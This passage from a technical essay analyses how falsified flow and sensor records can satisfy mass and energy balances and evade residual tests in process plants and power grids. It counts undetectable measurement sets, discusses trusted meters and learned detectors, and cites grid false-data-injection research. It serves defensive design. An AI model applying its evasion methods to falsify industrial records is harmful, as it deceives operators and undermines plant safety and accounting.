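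Bagajewicz gives a rule for finding such sets on a flow diagram. If the outside world is drawn as one more unit, equivalent sets come from streams that form a loop. In the four-stream network, F2 and F3 form a loop directly, and F1, F2 and F4 form another through the outside world. A leak counts as an extra stream. In another of his examples, a unit has readings of 100 upstream and 95 downstream, and a leak of 5. By the same rule, recording 100 downstream would hide the loss completely.

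The theory assumes that errors come from biased instruments and leaks. Bagajewicz notes that a method cannot estimate the sizes of errors in streams that form a loop, and he recommends dropping one stream from any such set of suspects. He also describes cases in which several errors look like fewer, which he considers less likely because the errors usually have to be the same size. The earlier example, in which F2 and F4 were each recorded 5 t/h too low, is one of these cases because it looks like a single false value of F1.

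Mei (2012), in *Detecting Gross Errors for Steady State Systems*, likewise holds that no algorithm can identify gross errors exactly in practice, and proposes reporting the most likely alternatives as well. Such a list helps an engineer investigate an alarm, but it doesn't help with a falsification equivalent to no error, which raises no alarm.

Security researchers derived the same algebra from the attacker's point of view. Grid operators use meter readings to estimate the state of the network, such as the voltage angle at each bus, or connection point. They then check the residuals, the differences between the readings and the values the estimated state implies. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration can introduce arbitrary errors into certain state variables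 without triggering this check. Liu and colleagues noted that existing methods for handling several interacting bad measurements seem at first glance able to defeat an attacker too.

In the grid notation, readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state, the matrix H converts it into the values the meters should show, and e is the measurement error. The attacker adds a = Hc, which shifts the estimated state by c. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step proof that this leaves the residuals unchanged. The residuals equal Sz for a matrix S that satisfies SH = 0, so S(z + Hc) = Sz.

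The four-stream network can be written in either form. If the state is the pair of branch flows, H has the rows (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Setting c to (10, −10) gives a = Hc = (0, 10, −10, 0), the same falsification as before. Since AH = 0, every vector Hc satisfies the balances, and in this network these are the only vectors that do.

The two fields differ mainly in what they assumed caused the errors. Bagajewicz and Jiang wanted to know which of several accidental faults had caused an alarm, and equivalence made the answer uncertain. Liu and colleagues assumed that a person was choosing the errors, and that person can use the same equivalence to avoid the alarm.

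### What an energy balance adds

Adding balances leaves fewer falsifications that satisfy all of them. Suppose, as before, that a heater warms F2 from 30 to 80 °C while F3 stays at 30 °C, so the true temperature of F4 is 60 °C. The false flows of 70 and 30 t/h would give a mixture at 65 °C, because 70 × 80 + 30 × 30 = 100 × 65. The recorded temperature is 60 °C, which leaves an energy imbalance of 500 t·°C/h. If each thermometer has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and each flow meter one of 1 t/h, the imbalance is about seven standard deviations. Moving only 1 t/h between the branches would give an imbalance of about 0.7 standard deviations.

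To pass this check, someone must also falsify a temperature, and which one they can use depends on what else the plant measures. Heating 60 t/h by 50 °C takes 3,000 in the same units, so a record of the heat supplied provides a second energy balance.

| Falsified records | Mixer energy imbalance | Heater energy imbalance |
|---|---:|---:|
| F2 = 70, F3 = 30 | 500 | −500 |
| The same flows, F4 at 65 °C | 0 | −500 |
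| The same flows, F2 at 72.9 °C | 0 | 0 |
| The same flows, F4 at 65 °C, heat supplied 3,500 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the recorded temperature of F4 satisfies the mixer balance but not the heater balance. Lowering the recorded temperature of F2 satisfies both, so the extra balance does not force the attacker to falsify a fourth measurement. If the thermometer on F2 were a trusted meter, one whose record the attacker cannot change, the attacker would have to falsify a fourth, because both the heat supply and the temperature of F4 would need to be false.

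### How far nonlinear balances hinder an attacker

Energy balances multiply measurements together, so the condition Aa = 0 does not cover them exactly, but the same limit applies. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes this limit geometrically for power grids. All the readings that satisfy the physical equations form a surface in the space of possible readings, and a residual test measures a record's distance from that surface. The surface is flat when the equations are linear and curved otherwise. In both cases, someone who knows the equations and the current state can move a record along the surface by any amount, as in the last two rows of the table.

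Curvature makes falsification harder to sustain. Adding 10 t/h to F2 and subtracting it from F3 satisfies the mass balances at every operating point, but the temperature change needed to satisfy the energy balance varies. If the plant moves to 60 t/h in each branch, the true mixture is at 55 °C and the falsified flows imply 59.2 °C. Adding the original 5 °C would give 60 °C and an energy imbalance of 100. A fixed falsification therefore becomes visible as the plant's operation changes, unless someone recalculates it for each reading.

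A falsifier who knows the equations only approximately also leaves a larger imbalance as the falsification grows. Suppose someone moves 10 t/h between the branches and uses a linear approximation to choose the false temperature of F2. The approximation gives 71.7 °C instead of 72.9 °C and leaves an energy imbalance of 83, slightly more than one standard deviation. Moving 5 t/h leaves an imbalance of 21, a quarter as much. Islam and colleagues prove a bound in which the contribution of curvature to the residual likewise grows with the square of the false change in state.

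Measured effects of this kind are small so far. Xiao and Weng tested false readings of different sizes against a residual test set to reject 5% of honest readings. The test flagged 3.0% of the smallest falsifications and 7.6% of the largest, which were thirty times larger. Their proof that such readings pass as often as honest ones assumes a perfect reconstruction of normal records, and they attribute the increase to finite data and modelling error. Bagajewicz listed extending equivalency theory to nonlinear cases among the work still to be done.

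### False values within tolerance

A falsification that violates the balances can also pass if the violation is small. Long data segments reveal even harmless miscalibrations, so a plant has to tolerate some persistent bias, and a person falsifying data can keep the violation within that tolerance.

Suppose a plant accepts any segment whose average imbalance at the splitter is within 2 t/h of zero. If the meters are perfect, someone can change F1 by up to 2 t/h in either direction. If meter 1 reads 1.5 t/h high, they can lower its record by up to 3.5 t/h. Comparing each segment with the plant's usual imbalance would remove most of the extra 1.5 t/h, but the comparison is only as good as the clean baseline, the period of supposedly honest records that defines the usual imbalance.

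A small falsification can affect a model more than its size suggests. If someone adds 1 t/h to F1 on warm days and subtracts 1 t/h on cold days, the average over the segment hardly changes, yet a model could learn a relation between weather and feed that does not exist. Testing the warm and cold days separately would detect the change about as easily as a constant bias of 1 t/h over the same number of readings, but the engineer would first have to think of sorting the data by weather.

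Small false values can also cause large errors in calculated quantities. In Tamhane and Mah's ammonia plant, only about 2% of the separator flow counts toward the overall hydrogen balance. If the separator had no meter and the plant calculated its hydrogen flow from that balance, falsifying a feed of about 90 mol/s by 1 mol/s would shift the result by roughly 50 mol/s.

Li and colleagues studied the equivalent weakness in simulated grids, where some changes in the grid's state barely affect any measurement. They falsified readings to match such changes, which shifted the estimated state by more than 5% while the residual stayed at about 0.00005. Their detector could find these attacks at noise levels up to about 0.01 in the normalised units used for grids, a level typical of the high-precision meters they modelled. Above roughly 0.08, an attacker could shift the estimated state by 5% unnoticed.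 Better meters therefore reduce this kind of falsification, but they do not help against falsifications that satisfy the balances exactly.

### Genuine data copied from another period

Genuine records from a week in July, copied into a week in October, satisfy the balances as well as they did in July. Their noise has the right size and correlations because it is real noise. A balance that uses only copied measurements from a single moment cannot distinguish the copy from genuine October records.

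Balances can still fail where copied and uncopied records meet. If someone copies only F2 and F3, and the feed was 110 t/h in July but is 100 t/h now, both units show an imbalance of 10 t/h. Tanks provide a similar check at the start and end of the copied stretch. If a tank holds 500 t in the last original hour and 430 t in the first copied hour, the recorded flows do not explain the 70 t drop. Neither discrepancy appears if the copied stretch covers all the connected meters and happens to match the tank levels at both ends.

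Islam and colleagues tested something close to this in a simulated grid, although with generated readings instead of copied ones. RL-iGAN, one of the attack methods they used for comparison, learns what normal sets of readings look like and produces new ones without regard to the grid's current state. When it replaced every reading the control center collected, 95.8% of the false sets passed the residual test. When it could replace only some of the readings, none passed, because the false readings were inconsistent with those from the remaining meters. Learned detectors, which also had recent readings to compare with, missed 11.7% of the full replacements on average.

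That result suggests checking for copied data against records outside the balances, such as weather, deliveries and laboratory samples, which someone may not have copied. A search for repeated values would also find an exact copy, since two weeks of genuine measurements almost never have identical noise, but it would miss a copy with a little fresh noise added.

### Relations learned from past measurements

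Someone with past readings can falsify data consistently without the plant's drawings. If the two branch flows have varied independently, the four meters' readings vary, apart from noise, in only two directions, which principal-component analysis recovers. These are the directions that satisfy the balances. But past readings may not reveal every falsification that would balance. If F2 has always been 60% of the feed, the readings show all four flows rising and falling together and don't show that a 70/30 split would also balance.

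Nonlinear relations are harder to learn. Xiao and Weng used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings and then reconstructs them. They prove that an ordinary autoencoder can reconstruct every normal reading perfectly and still produce physically impossible readings when someone alters the compressed values. They therefore built in the general form of the power-flow equations and had the network learn only the grid's line parameters. With up to 1,440 past sets of readings from each of six simulated grids, the falsifications passed the residual test at about the same rate as unfalsified data, but the success rate fell when there were fewer past readings. The process-plant equivalent would be knowing that heat flow is proportional to flow times temperature without knowing the plant's heat capacities.

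Learning the relations from noisy data always introduces some error, which makes part of the falsification visible. Li and colleagues show that this part is proportional to the size of the falsification and to the noise, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of past readings. If 1% of the falsification is visible in the four-stream network, moving 10 t/h between the branches has a visible part of about 0.14 t/h. This is too small to notice in a single reading, but the global test would detect it with 90% probability after about 630 independent readings. Long segments are therefore a defence against someone who has only approximate relations.

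Li and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs more precise estimates than the defender. Their argument concerns relations that both sides estimate from data. The need for precision offers little protection for mass balances, because an attacker can read their coefficients, 1 and −1, off a flow diagram without error. The argument applies better to energy balances, pump curves and other relations with measured coefficients.

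### Can learned detectors find what balances miss?

A common reply to these results is that machine learning can use more than the balances. The readings of 100, 70, 30 and 100 t/h are possible, but they may be unusual for this plant, or implausible an hour after readings of 60 and 40 t/h. A detector trained on past operation could flag them for either reason.

The reply is correct, but it turns the screen into a test for unusual operation. An honest record with the same flows would look identical, so a detector that rejects the falsified record must also reject the honest one. The detector can find only falsifications that make the plant appear to run unusually, and it will also reject honest records of unusual operation, such as start-ups and upsets. If someone changes F2 from 60 to 64 t/h in a plant where it often reaches 65, the detector has little evidence of the change.

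Some learned detectors do not use this extra information. The one Xiao and Weng tested measures a trained network's error in reconstructing each reading, which is another distance from the surface of valid readings. It missed 96.9% of the falsified readings, slightly more than the 95.1% that the ordinary residual test missed.

Islam and colleagues ran a harder test on a simulated grid of 300 buses, 87 of them with sensors, using a year of real hourly demand. Their attack learned approximate grid relations from past readings and imitated normal patterns over time. They tested it against ten detectors trained on labelled examples of this attack and seven others, an advantage a plant would not normally have. Across attackers who controlled 10% to 100% of the sensors, the detectors missed an average of 84.3% of the falsified hours and the residual test missed 83.5%. The false readings shifted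 the estimated distribution of demand by 22% of total demand.

The same experiment shows why detectors should include physical checks. One of the simpler attacks evaded a graph-based neural network 90% of the time, but only 12% of the time after Islam and colleagues gave the network measures of physical consistency. The best detector, which also used physical checks, missed 11% of falsifications across all eight attacks, but 74% of those from the attack that learned the grid's relations. Much of the improvement on cruder attacks came from checking physical relations, but a consistent falsification satisfies those relations and leaves no violation for the checks to detect.

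These detectors may be more useful for screening whole segments than single hours. On average they flagged about 16% of falsified hours and 5% of honest ones. If alarms in different hours were independent, a plant that rejected every 100-hour segment with ten or more alarms would reject about 95% of falsified segments and 4% of honest ones. Alarms in neighbouring hours are probably related, so the real figures would be worse, but counting alarms over a segment is still better than judging each hour alone.

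In *GenAI-FDIA*, Razzaque and Hira (2026) found stronger evidence for learned detectors, though only in some settings. They trained 20 generative models to produce false data for three simulated grids and tested the results on a detector that learns how readings change over time. On the two grids with linear equations, the detector caught every falsification from most of the models and missed at most 7.4% from any one. On the grid with nonlinear equations, it missed between 23.6% and 93.5%, depending on the model. The nonlinear dataset was also far larger, with about 35,000 samples instead of 2,000, so the experiment does not show whether the nonlinear equations or the additional training data made the falsifications harder to detect.

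The comparison is less informative because the residual test in that study was unusually weak. For the 30-bus grid, Razzaque and Hira used the data to set the test's threshold at 330,000. The grid has 42 more measurements than unknowns, so the theoretical 5% limit would have been about 58. Either the assumed noise or the equations fitted the unfalsified data poorly, and some data that passed their test would have failed a properly calibrated one.

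Li and colleagues' detector estimates the space of valid readings from recent records and measures how much of each new reading lies outside it. It found low-magnitude attacks that several other learned detectors missed or located poorly, especially on larger grids. But Li and colleagues also prove that an exact falsification a = Hc has no component outside the true space. Any response from their detector must therefore come from an error in either the attacker's or the detector's estimate of that space. The detector would miss an exact falsification in a direction that the plant's normal operation already covers.

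Another weakness for screening training data is that the detector subtracts the average of the window it examines. If a constant falsification is present in a fraction f of the readings, only 1 − f of its visible part remains after the subtraction, and nothing remains if it lasts for the whole window. A plant using this method on a suspect segment would have to include enough records from outside the segment to keep the falsification detectable.

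Adding known relations to the balances, such as the link between a valve's position and its flow, is better than adding a general description of normal operation, because these relations also hold when the plant is operated in a new way. If the valve on F2 is recorded at the position for 60 t/h, a flow of 70 t/h stands out. But someone who can edit the flow can often edit the valve position too, and a falsification that satisfies both the balances and the added relations still passes.

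A trusted meter limits which records can change. If nobody can alter the record of F2, then p must be zero in the pattern (p + q, p, q, p + q), which rules out the swap between the branches. The only remaining falsification that satisfies both balances changes F1, F3 and F4 by the same amount.

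## How many measurements a screen needs

One way to measure how hard a screen is to evade is to count the records a person must change together to hide a false value. Engineers can calculate this number before they look at any data.

The smallest undetectable set for a measurement is the smallest group of measurements, including that one, that someone can falsify together while still satisfying every balance. In the four-stream network, undetectable falsifications change F1, F2, F3 and F4 by (p + q, p, q, p + q). An equal and opposite change to F3 can offset a false value of F2, so the smallest set for F2 has two measurements. A false value of F1 requires the same change to F4 and a change to at least one branch, F2 or F3, so its smallest set has three.

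### Loops in the flow diagram

When every stream has a flow meter, engineers can read these sets off the flow diagram. They follow Bagajewicz's rule and draw the outside world as one more unit, which sends F1 to the splitter and receives F4 from the mixer. A false value on one stream breaks the balance at the units on both ends. Restoring either balance means changing another stream at that unit, which breaks the balance at the next unit, and this continues until the changed streams form a loop. Any loop balances if all its records change by the same amount, rising on streams that run one way around it and falling on those that run the other way. The smallest undetectable set for a stream is therefore the shortest loop through it.

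A computer can find that loop by deleting the stream and searching for the shortest route between the two units it joined. With F1 deleted, the shortest route from the outside world to the splitter runs back along F4 and one branch. This route has two streams, so the loop has three, including F1. The search is fast even for thousands of streams.

The shortest possible loops in a fully metered network consist of two streams that join the same two units, as F2 and F3 do. This shared connection makes their test statistics tie and also lets someone falsify both undetected. Such a pair is easy to overlook when one of the two units is the outside world. In Bagajewicz's six-stream example, streams S3 and S6 both leave the plant from the same unit, so someone can move flow from one record to the other. For each of the other four streams, the smallest set of measurements that can be falsified undetected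 has three members.

### Streams without meters

An unmeasured stream can take whatever flow the balances require, so the falsifier does not have to alter a reading for it. Only the metered streams in a loop therefore count towards its length. If F3 has no meter, the smallest set for F2 falls from two readings to one, and those for F1 and F4 fall from three to two.

The effect is larger in Tamhane and Mah's example network, which has ten units, ten metered streams and six unmetered ones. Merging the units joined by unmetered streams reduces the ten balances to five. Applying the loop rule to their diagram gives the following sizes.

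| Metered streams | Smallest set, six streams unmetered | Smallest set, all sixteen metered |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 and 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 and 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 5, 8 and 9 | 3 | 5 |

With the six measurements missing, nothing checks stream 1, and most of the other meters can be checked against only one other meter. Adding the missing measurements would provide a check on stream 1, and anyone falsifying any other stream would have to falsify four or five records.

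Accepting unexplained losses has the same effect as removing a meter. If an engineer accepts a leak at the splitter as the explanation for any imbalance there, the leak becomes an unmetered stream out of the process. F1 then forms a loop with that stream, so no balance checks F1. *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (Sandberg and Teixeira, 2016) treats the general problem, defining an attack as undetectable whenever some unknown disturbance could explain it. When a system has at least as many possible disturbances as measurements, someone can falsify a single signal without detection.

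### Other balances and the security index

Balances on individual substances, reactions and energy have coefficients other than 1 and −1, so the loop rule does not apply to them. The general definition uses C, the balance matrix left after eliminating unmeasured quantities. An undetectable set is a group of meters whose columns in C sum to zero when each is multiplied by some nonzero number. Those multipliers are the sizes of the false changes.

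In Tamhane and Mah's ammonia plant, if the purged fraction is known to be 2%, the two hydrogen meters form an undetectable pair, as do the two argon meters, and the three nitrogen meters form an undetectable set. Falsifying the ammonia record undetected requires changing four measurements, because ammonia appears in both the nitrogen and hydrogen balances.

Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson introduced the same count for power grids in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks* and called it the security index of a measurement. In grid estimation, a hidden falsification has the form a = Hc, and the index of measurement k is the smallest number of nonzero entries Hc can have when its kth entry is 1. The five power-flow meters in their small worked example have indices of 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2.

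That example also shows that ordinary measures of redundancy can overstate how well a value is protected. Someone can falsify the first flow by changing just one other record, even though its estimate draws on four of the five readings. Sandberg and colleagues studied a 14-bus test grid with 54 meters for 13 unknown voltage angles, which is more meters than a real grid would normally have. The usual redundancy measures had no simple relation to the number of meters an attacker needed to alter, but they did track the smallest total change that hides a false value of a given size.

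The two indices can differ greatly, as they do in the ammonia plant. Hiding a 3 mol/s increase in the recorded hydrogen feed requires falsifying only one other record, the hydrogen flow leaving the separator. But that record must rise by about 150 mol/s from 205, which an engineer might well notice. Changing four records allows much smaller changes: the hydrogen feed rises by 3 mol/s, the nitrogen feed and the nitrogen entering the reactor by 1 each, and the ammonia product by 2. These changes look like slightly higher production. A small undetectable set is therefore a warning, but the falsification that is easiest to hide may involve more meters.

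Finding the smallest set for general balances is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time unless P = NP. *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks in Power Networks* (Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues, 2012) proves this, even for matrices structured like a power grid. The paper also shows that the problem becomes easy when every line and bus in the grid has a meter, because it then reduces to finding the cut with the least total weight that splits a network in two.

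Worst-case hardness matters less for a single section of a plant. With 60 meters there are about 490,000 groups of four and 50 million groups of six, and a computer can test them all. If it finds no undetectable set of up to six meters, any exact falsification must involve at least seven.

### How many false records a screen can handle

Suppose someone can change at most k records and the engineer does not know which ones. Ignoring noise, the engineer can use the balances to detect any such falsification if every undetectable set contains more than k measurements. Identifying the false records requires every undetectable set to contain more than 2k measurements.

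The factor of two arises because two falsifications are equivalent, and so look alike, when their difference satisfies every balance. If each involves at most k meters, their difference involves at most 2k. So if every undetectable set has more than 2k meters, only one explanation with k or fewer false records can fit.

Sandberg and Teixeira prove both rules for systems that change over time. *Linear system security* (2017) gives an example with seven sensors in which an attacker must falsify at least five to escape detection but only three to prevent the operator from recovering the true values.

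*Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks* (2016) compares the rules to error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that a receiver can detect or correct errors. The four-stream network, with a smallest set of two, is like a message with a single parity bit. The balances detect any one false record but cannot always locate it. Sandberg and Teixeira's theorem also applies to individual measurements. Since the smallest set for F1 has three meters, an engineer who knows that at most one record is false can tell whether F1 is false and, if so, by how much.

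Maintenance records can support a small k for accidental faults. When data in the historian may have been edited, k depends on which accounts can change which measurements. If one account can edit every flow, adding meters will not make the screen sufficient.

The rules become useful again if different systems store different records. For example, one historian could hold F1 and F2 and another F3 and F4, with no account able to write to both. Every hidden falsification in the four-stream network changes at least one record in each historian, so someone who controls only one cannot produce any of them. If F2 and F3 shared a historian, someone who controlled it could swap recorded flow between the branches undetected. In general, the streams in each historian must not form a loop by themselves. A plant-wide historian that copies both sets of records would defeat this arrangement unless the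 screen read the originals.

### Which meters to trust

Let n be the number of measurements and p the number of independent balances left after eliminating unmeasured quantities. The falsifications that satisfy every balance have n − p degrees of freedom. Each trusted meter removes at most one of these, because its reading cannot be falsified, so ruling out all such falsifications requires at least n − p trusted meters. In the example, that is 4 − 2 = 2.

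Five of the six possible pairs of trusted meters rule out hidden falsification. Trusting F2 and F3, for example, forces p and q to zero. The exception is trusting F1 and F4, which requires only that p + q be zero, so someone can still record the branches as 70 and 30 t/h. The F1 and F4 records should always agree, so trusting the second adds no information about the branches.

In a flow network, a set of trusted meters determines every other flow exactly when the untrusted streams form no loop. The same condition applies to unmeasured streams, because a record that someone may have falsified is no more useful than a missing one. Tamhane and Mah's ten-unit network, with six streams unmetered, needs five trusted meters, one from each row of the table.

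*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) establishes the corresponding result for power grids. Protecting a set of basic measurements, just large enough to determine the state of the grid, is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. The paper also proposes verifying selected state variables independently. A plant could do something similar by taking occasional readings with a portable flow meter and storing them outside the historian, although these would protect only the hours they covered.

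The cheapest sufficient set of meters to protect is easy to find. An engineer ranks the meters by the cost of protecting them and, starting with the most expensive, leaves each one untrusted unless it would complete an undetectable set with those already left untrusted. The engineer then protects the rest. This procedure finds the cheapest set for any linear balances, even when the smallest undetectable sets are hard to calculate.

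A plant that cannot afford n − p trusted meters still benefits from having some. *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem* (2012) calculates the security index for grids in which some measurements are already protected. The equivalent calculation on a flow diagram ignores any loop that contains a trusted stream. One trusted meter on F2 raises the size of the smallest set for F3 from two to three. Placing it on F1 instead protects F4 completely but leaves the branches as exposed as before.

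Noise also makes the position of the trusted meter matter. In the ammonia plant, trusting either hydrogen meter removes the undetectable pair in principle. But if the feed meter is trusted, changing the separator record by 50 mol/s shifts the hydrogen balance by only 1 mol/s, less than half the feed meter's standard deviation. Trusting the separator meter is better because a false feed value then shifts the balance by the full amount of the error.

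### Ways to add redundancy

A plant can add meters, balances or independent records, and each protects against different things. The energy balances here come from the earlier example, with a heater on F2. For the four-stream network, the smallest undetectable sets change as follows.

| Addition | F1 or F4 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second meter on F2, same historian | 3 | 3 | 3 |
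| Second meter on F2, trusted record | 3 | No hidden change possible | 3 |
| Energy balances at heater and mixer, same historian | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A second meter on F2 makes accidental faults easier to detect. It raises the noncentrality of an error of b t/h on the original meter from 0.4b² to about 0.63b². For an error of 5 t/h, the chance of detection from one set of readings rises from 82% to more than 90%. The network can also detect any two false records and identify any single false record.

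A duplicate measurement does not hinder someone who can edit the whole historian, because they can change the second record too. If it is stored on the same compromised system, it adds statistical redundancy but no adversarial redundancy. It also does not reduce the number of trusted meters required, because it adds one measurement and one balance, so n − p stays at two. Recording the duplicate on a separate system makes it a trusted meter.

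Component balances can be more powerful because they add equations without necessarily adding flow meters. Tamhane and Mah's unit has two inlets and two outlets. With only a total flow balance, someone could change any two of the four flow records and still satisfy it. With balances on three substances, the only undetectable change is to multiply all four flows by the same factor. The smallest number of records that can be changed without detection therefore rises from two to four, and the number of trusted meters required falls from three to one. This assumes that the compositions are known exactly and have not been falsified. If the laboratory results are stored in the same historian as the flows, they are additional records that someone could edit.

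Measuring a tank's level adds a check that becomes stronger over time. If someone records 5 t/h more entering a tank than actually entered, they can hide the difference by raising the recorded level. After 100 hours, the false level must account for an extra 500 t, which may exceed the tank's capacity. They would then have to falsify another flow instead. Manual level readings at the start and end of a segment, kept outside the historian, would expose the difference sooner.

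Many plants already have some independently held records. For example, a buyer or tax authority may keep its own copy of readings from the meters used for sales and taxes. These meters usually sit where material enters or leaves the site, in the positions of F1 and F4, so they can confirm total throughput but not how the flow divides inside the plant.

Calculated measurements offer another kind of redundancy. *Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) describes an oil field on the Norwegian continental shelf where each well has one physical flow meter and two virtual ones, which estimate flow from other readings such as pressure and temperature. One virtual meter uses a physical model, and the other uses a model trained on production data. According to the paper, installing physical meters at every useful point is rarely feasible or affordable.

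In spring 2021, the physical model for one well repeatedly estimated zero flow while the well was producing, and the measurement test also flagged the other meters. The test identified the well but not the faulty meter, so additional rules were needed to single out the wrong estimate. Three such estimates may provide less protection against falsification than their number suggests, because someone who can alter the pressures and temperatures can influence both virtual meters, and a model trained on falsified flows may reproduce the false values.

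### What sensor-network design pays for

Chemical engineers have written extensively about where to put instruments. Bagajewicz describes the standard problem as minimising cost while meeting requirements for precision, reliability and robustness to gross errors. Robustness includes detecting errors above a given size, keeping adequate precision after discarding a bad reading, and limiting how far an undetected error spreads through reconciliation.

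In his example, a feed splits into two outlets. One outlet passes through a second unit and can have a meter on either side of that unit. Flow meters with precisions of 3%, 2% and 1% cost 800, 1,500 and 2,500. The last column below comes from applying the loop rule to his layouts.

| Requirement beyond basic precision | Meters | Cost | Smallest undetectable set |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| At least two ways to estimate each key flow | 3 | 3,100 | 2 for every meter |
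| Looser precision limits still met after losing one meter | 4 | 3,900 | 2 or 3, depending on the meter |
| Detect errors of 3.9 times meter precision | 3 | 4,800 | 2 for every meter |
| Original precision limits still met after losing one meter | 3 | 5,500 | 2 for every meter |
| Detect errors of 3.4 times meter precision | 4 | 8,300 | 2 or 3, depending on the meter |

The table lists the error sizes that the test detects half the time. Moving from the cheapest layout to the most expensive one costs 5,200 and makes smaller faults detectable, but someone can still falsify the feed and the direct outlet together without being detected. The fourth meter helps only the branch that passes through the second unit. Much of the extra spending improves precision without making the joint falsification detectable.

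Every layout in the table needs two trusted meters to rule out hidden falsification. Bagajewicz's figures exclude the cost of protecting records, so we cannot tell from them whether storing two meters' records separately would be cheaper than buying better instruments. The comparison seems worth making because the expensive layout alone does not rule out hidden falsification. Designers could add a constraint to the existing optimisation that untrusted streams form no loop. However, when Bagajewicz reviewed the field in 2003, industry had not yet adopted even ordinary instrument-upgrade design.

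### Measuring the damage that conservation prevents

Counting rules show whether a hidden falsification exists, but plant operators may also want to know how much harm someone with limited access could do. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) measured this for pedestrian counters in Melbourne. Pedestrian flow is roughly conserved, because people who walk into a junction also walk out unless they enter a building or board a train.

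Their model estimates flows on every street from 58 counters and raises an alarm when new counts disagree with its predictions. One version also penalises violations of flow conservation, during training and in the alarm score. The simulated attacker knows the whole model and searches for false counts that distort the estimated flows as much as possible without triggering the alarm. The attack margin is the fraction by which the conservation penalty reduces this worst-case distortion when both versions have the same false-alarm rate.

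With one counter compromised, the attacker could misattribute 9.4% of the city's pedestrian-hours without the conservation constraint and 4.3% with it, a margin of 0.54. With 20 compromised, about a third of the counters, the attacker could misattribute 62.8% without the constraint, which reduced this by about 12 percentage points, a margin of 0.19. The margin is smaller because an attacker who controls more counters can more easily construct a false flow pattern that conserves people.

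These margins are estimates against one attack algorithm, and Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues say that a stronger one would lower them. They also found that the number of hidden directions predicts damage poorly. Conservation removed about 41% of those directions whether the attacker had one counter or 20, but the margin fell by almost two thirds from one counter to 20.

Two other results should apply to plants. With five compromised counters, the margin was 0.39 when the model used the real street network and 0.09 when it linked places by distance. The distance-based version still caught simple attacks well, so catching crude falsifications is weak evidence that a learned model has captured the balances. Conservation also stopped being useful when the model allowed unlimited numbers of people to enter or leave at junctions, and the same would happen in a plant if engineers attributed every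 imbalance to a leak.

The margins do not carry over to a process plant. Only 1.18% of Melbourne's street segments had a counter, so merging the junctions that uncounted streets join would almost certainly leave no exact balance to check. The benefit came from a model that favoured plausible flows, which limits damage but does not rule it out. In a well-metered plant, exact balances can protect better against someone who can alter only a few records. If every set of meters that could be falsified together without detection has more than k meters, someone who can alter only k records can hide only changes that fit within noise and tolerance.

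The Melbourne attacker also changed live counts, while the archive used to train the detector and set its alarm stayed clean. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues call the assumption of a clean archive the weakest link, because someone who reaches the archive corrupts the detector before it is put into use. A plant screening its own historian can't make that assumption, because the archive is the data it is checking.

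## Attacks tried on simulated processes and water testbeds

Most of the balances so far assume steady operation. If a tank takes in 100 t/h while the plant draws 80 t/h from it, a steady-state balance shows an imbalance of 20 t/h even though every meter is right. Widening the alarm limit to allow for this would also let a falsification of the same size pass. A better solution is to include the accumulation term, which requires the tank's recorded contents to rise by 20 t each hour.

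Researchers have tested such dynamic balances, along with other detectors that predict how a plant will change. Most of their simulated attackers falsify readings while the plant is running, to mislead a controller or an operator. The experiments are still relevant to training data because they measure how much falsification a detector misses.

### Linking one hour to the next

For a tank, the balance over hour k is

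Mₖ = Mₖ₋₁ + Iₖ − Oₖ

where M is the mass in the tank at the end of the hour, and I and O are the masses that flowed in and out during it. Suppose the recorded contents have a standard deviation of 5 t and each hourly flow has one of 1 t. Noise then gives one hour's balance a standard deviation of √(25 + 25 + 1 + 1), or 7.2 t. If someone records the inflow as 1 t/h too high, no single hour will reveal it.

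Summing the hourly balances makes the false inflow easier to detect, because every level reading between the first and the last cancels out. The false inflow accumulates, while the noise grows slowly.

| Period | Total discrepancy | Standard deviation of the noise | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 1 t | 7.2 t | 0.14 |
| 24 hours | 24 t | 9.9 t | 2.4 |
| 100 hours | 100 t | 15.8 t | 6.3 |

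These figures assume that the errors in different hours are independent.

Dynamic reconciliation uses the same information without discarding the readings in between. It treats the values from every hour as separate unknowns and writes all the balances as one set of equations. For two hours, the matrix is:

| | M₀ | I₁ | O₁ | M₁ | I₂ | O₂ | M₂ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hour 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
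| Hour 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The two rows share the column for M₁ because the contents at the end of the first hour are also the contents at the start of the second. Each additional hour adds one row. The resulting system has the form Ax = 0, so the reconciliation formula and the tests for steady flow networks apply without change.

The choice of test matters more as more balances are stacked. With 24 hourly balances, the global test has 24 degrees of freedom, most of which contribute only noise. It has about a 32% chance of detecting the false inflow of 1 t/h at a 5% false-alarm rate. A likelihood-ratio test for a constant error in the inflow detects it about 85% of the time. This test is more sensitive because it is designed for one pattern, so someone could largely evade it by alternately raising and lowering the record. Neither test can detect equal increases in the recorded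 inflow and outflow, because these satisfy every balance.

### Reconciliation applied to cyberattacks

Reibelt, Matthes and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *D4R* (direct discrete dynamic data reconciliation), proposed this kind of stacking specifically for detecting cyberattacks. Their model's equations predict the plant's next state from its present state and control inputs. They stack a set of these equations for each time step, along with any relations that hold at a single moment, such as the balance of flows at a junction.

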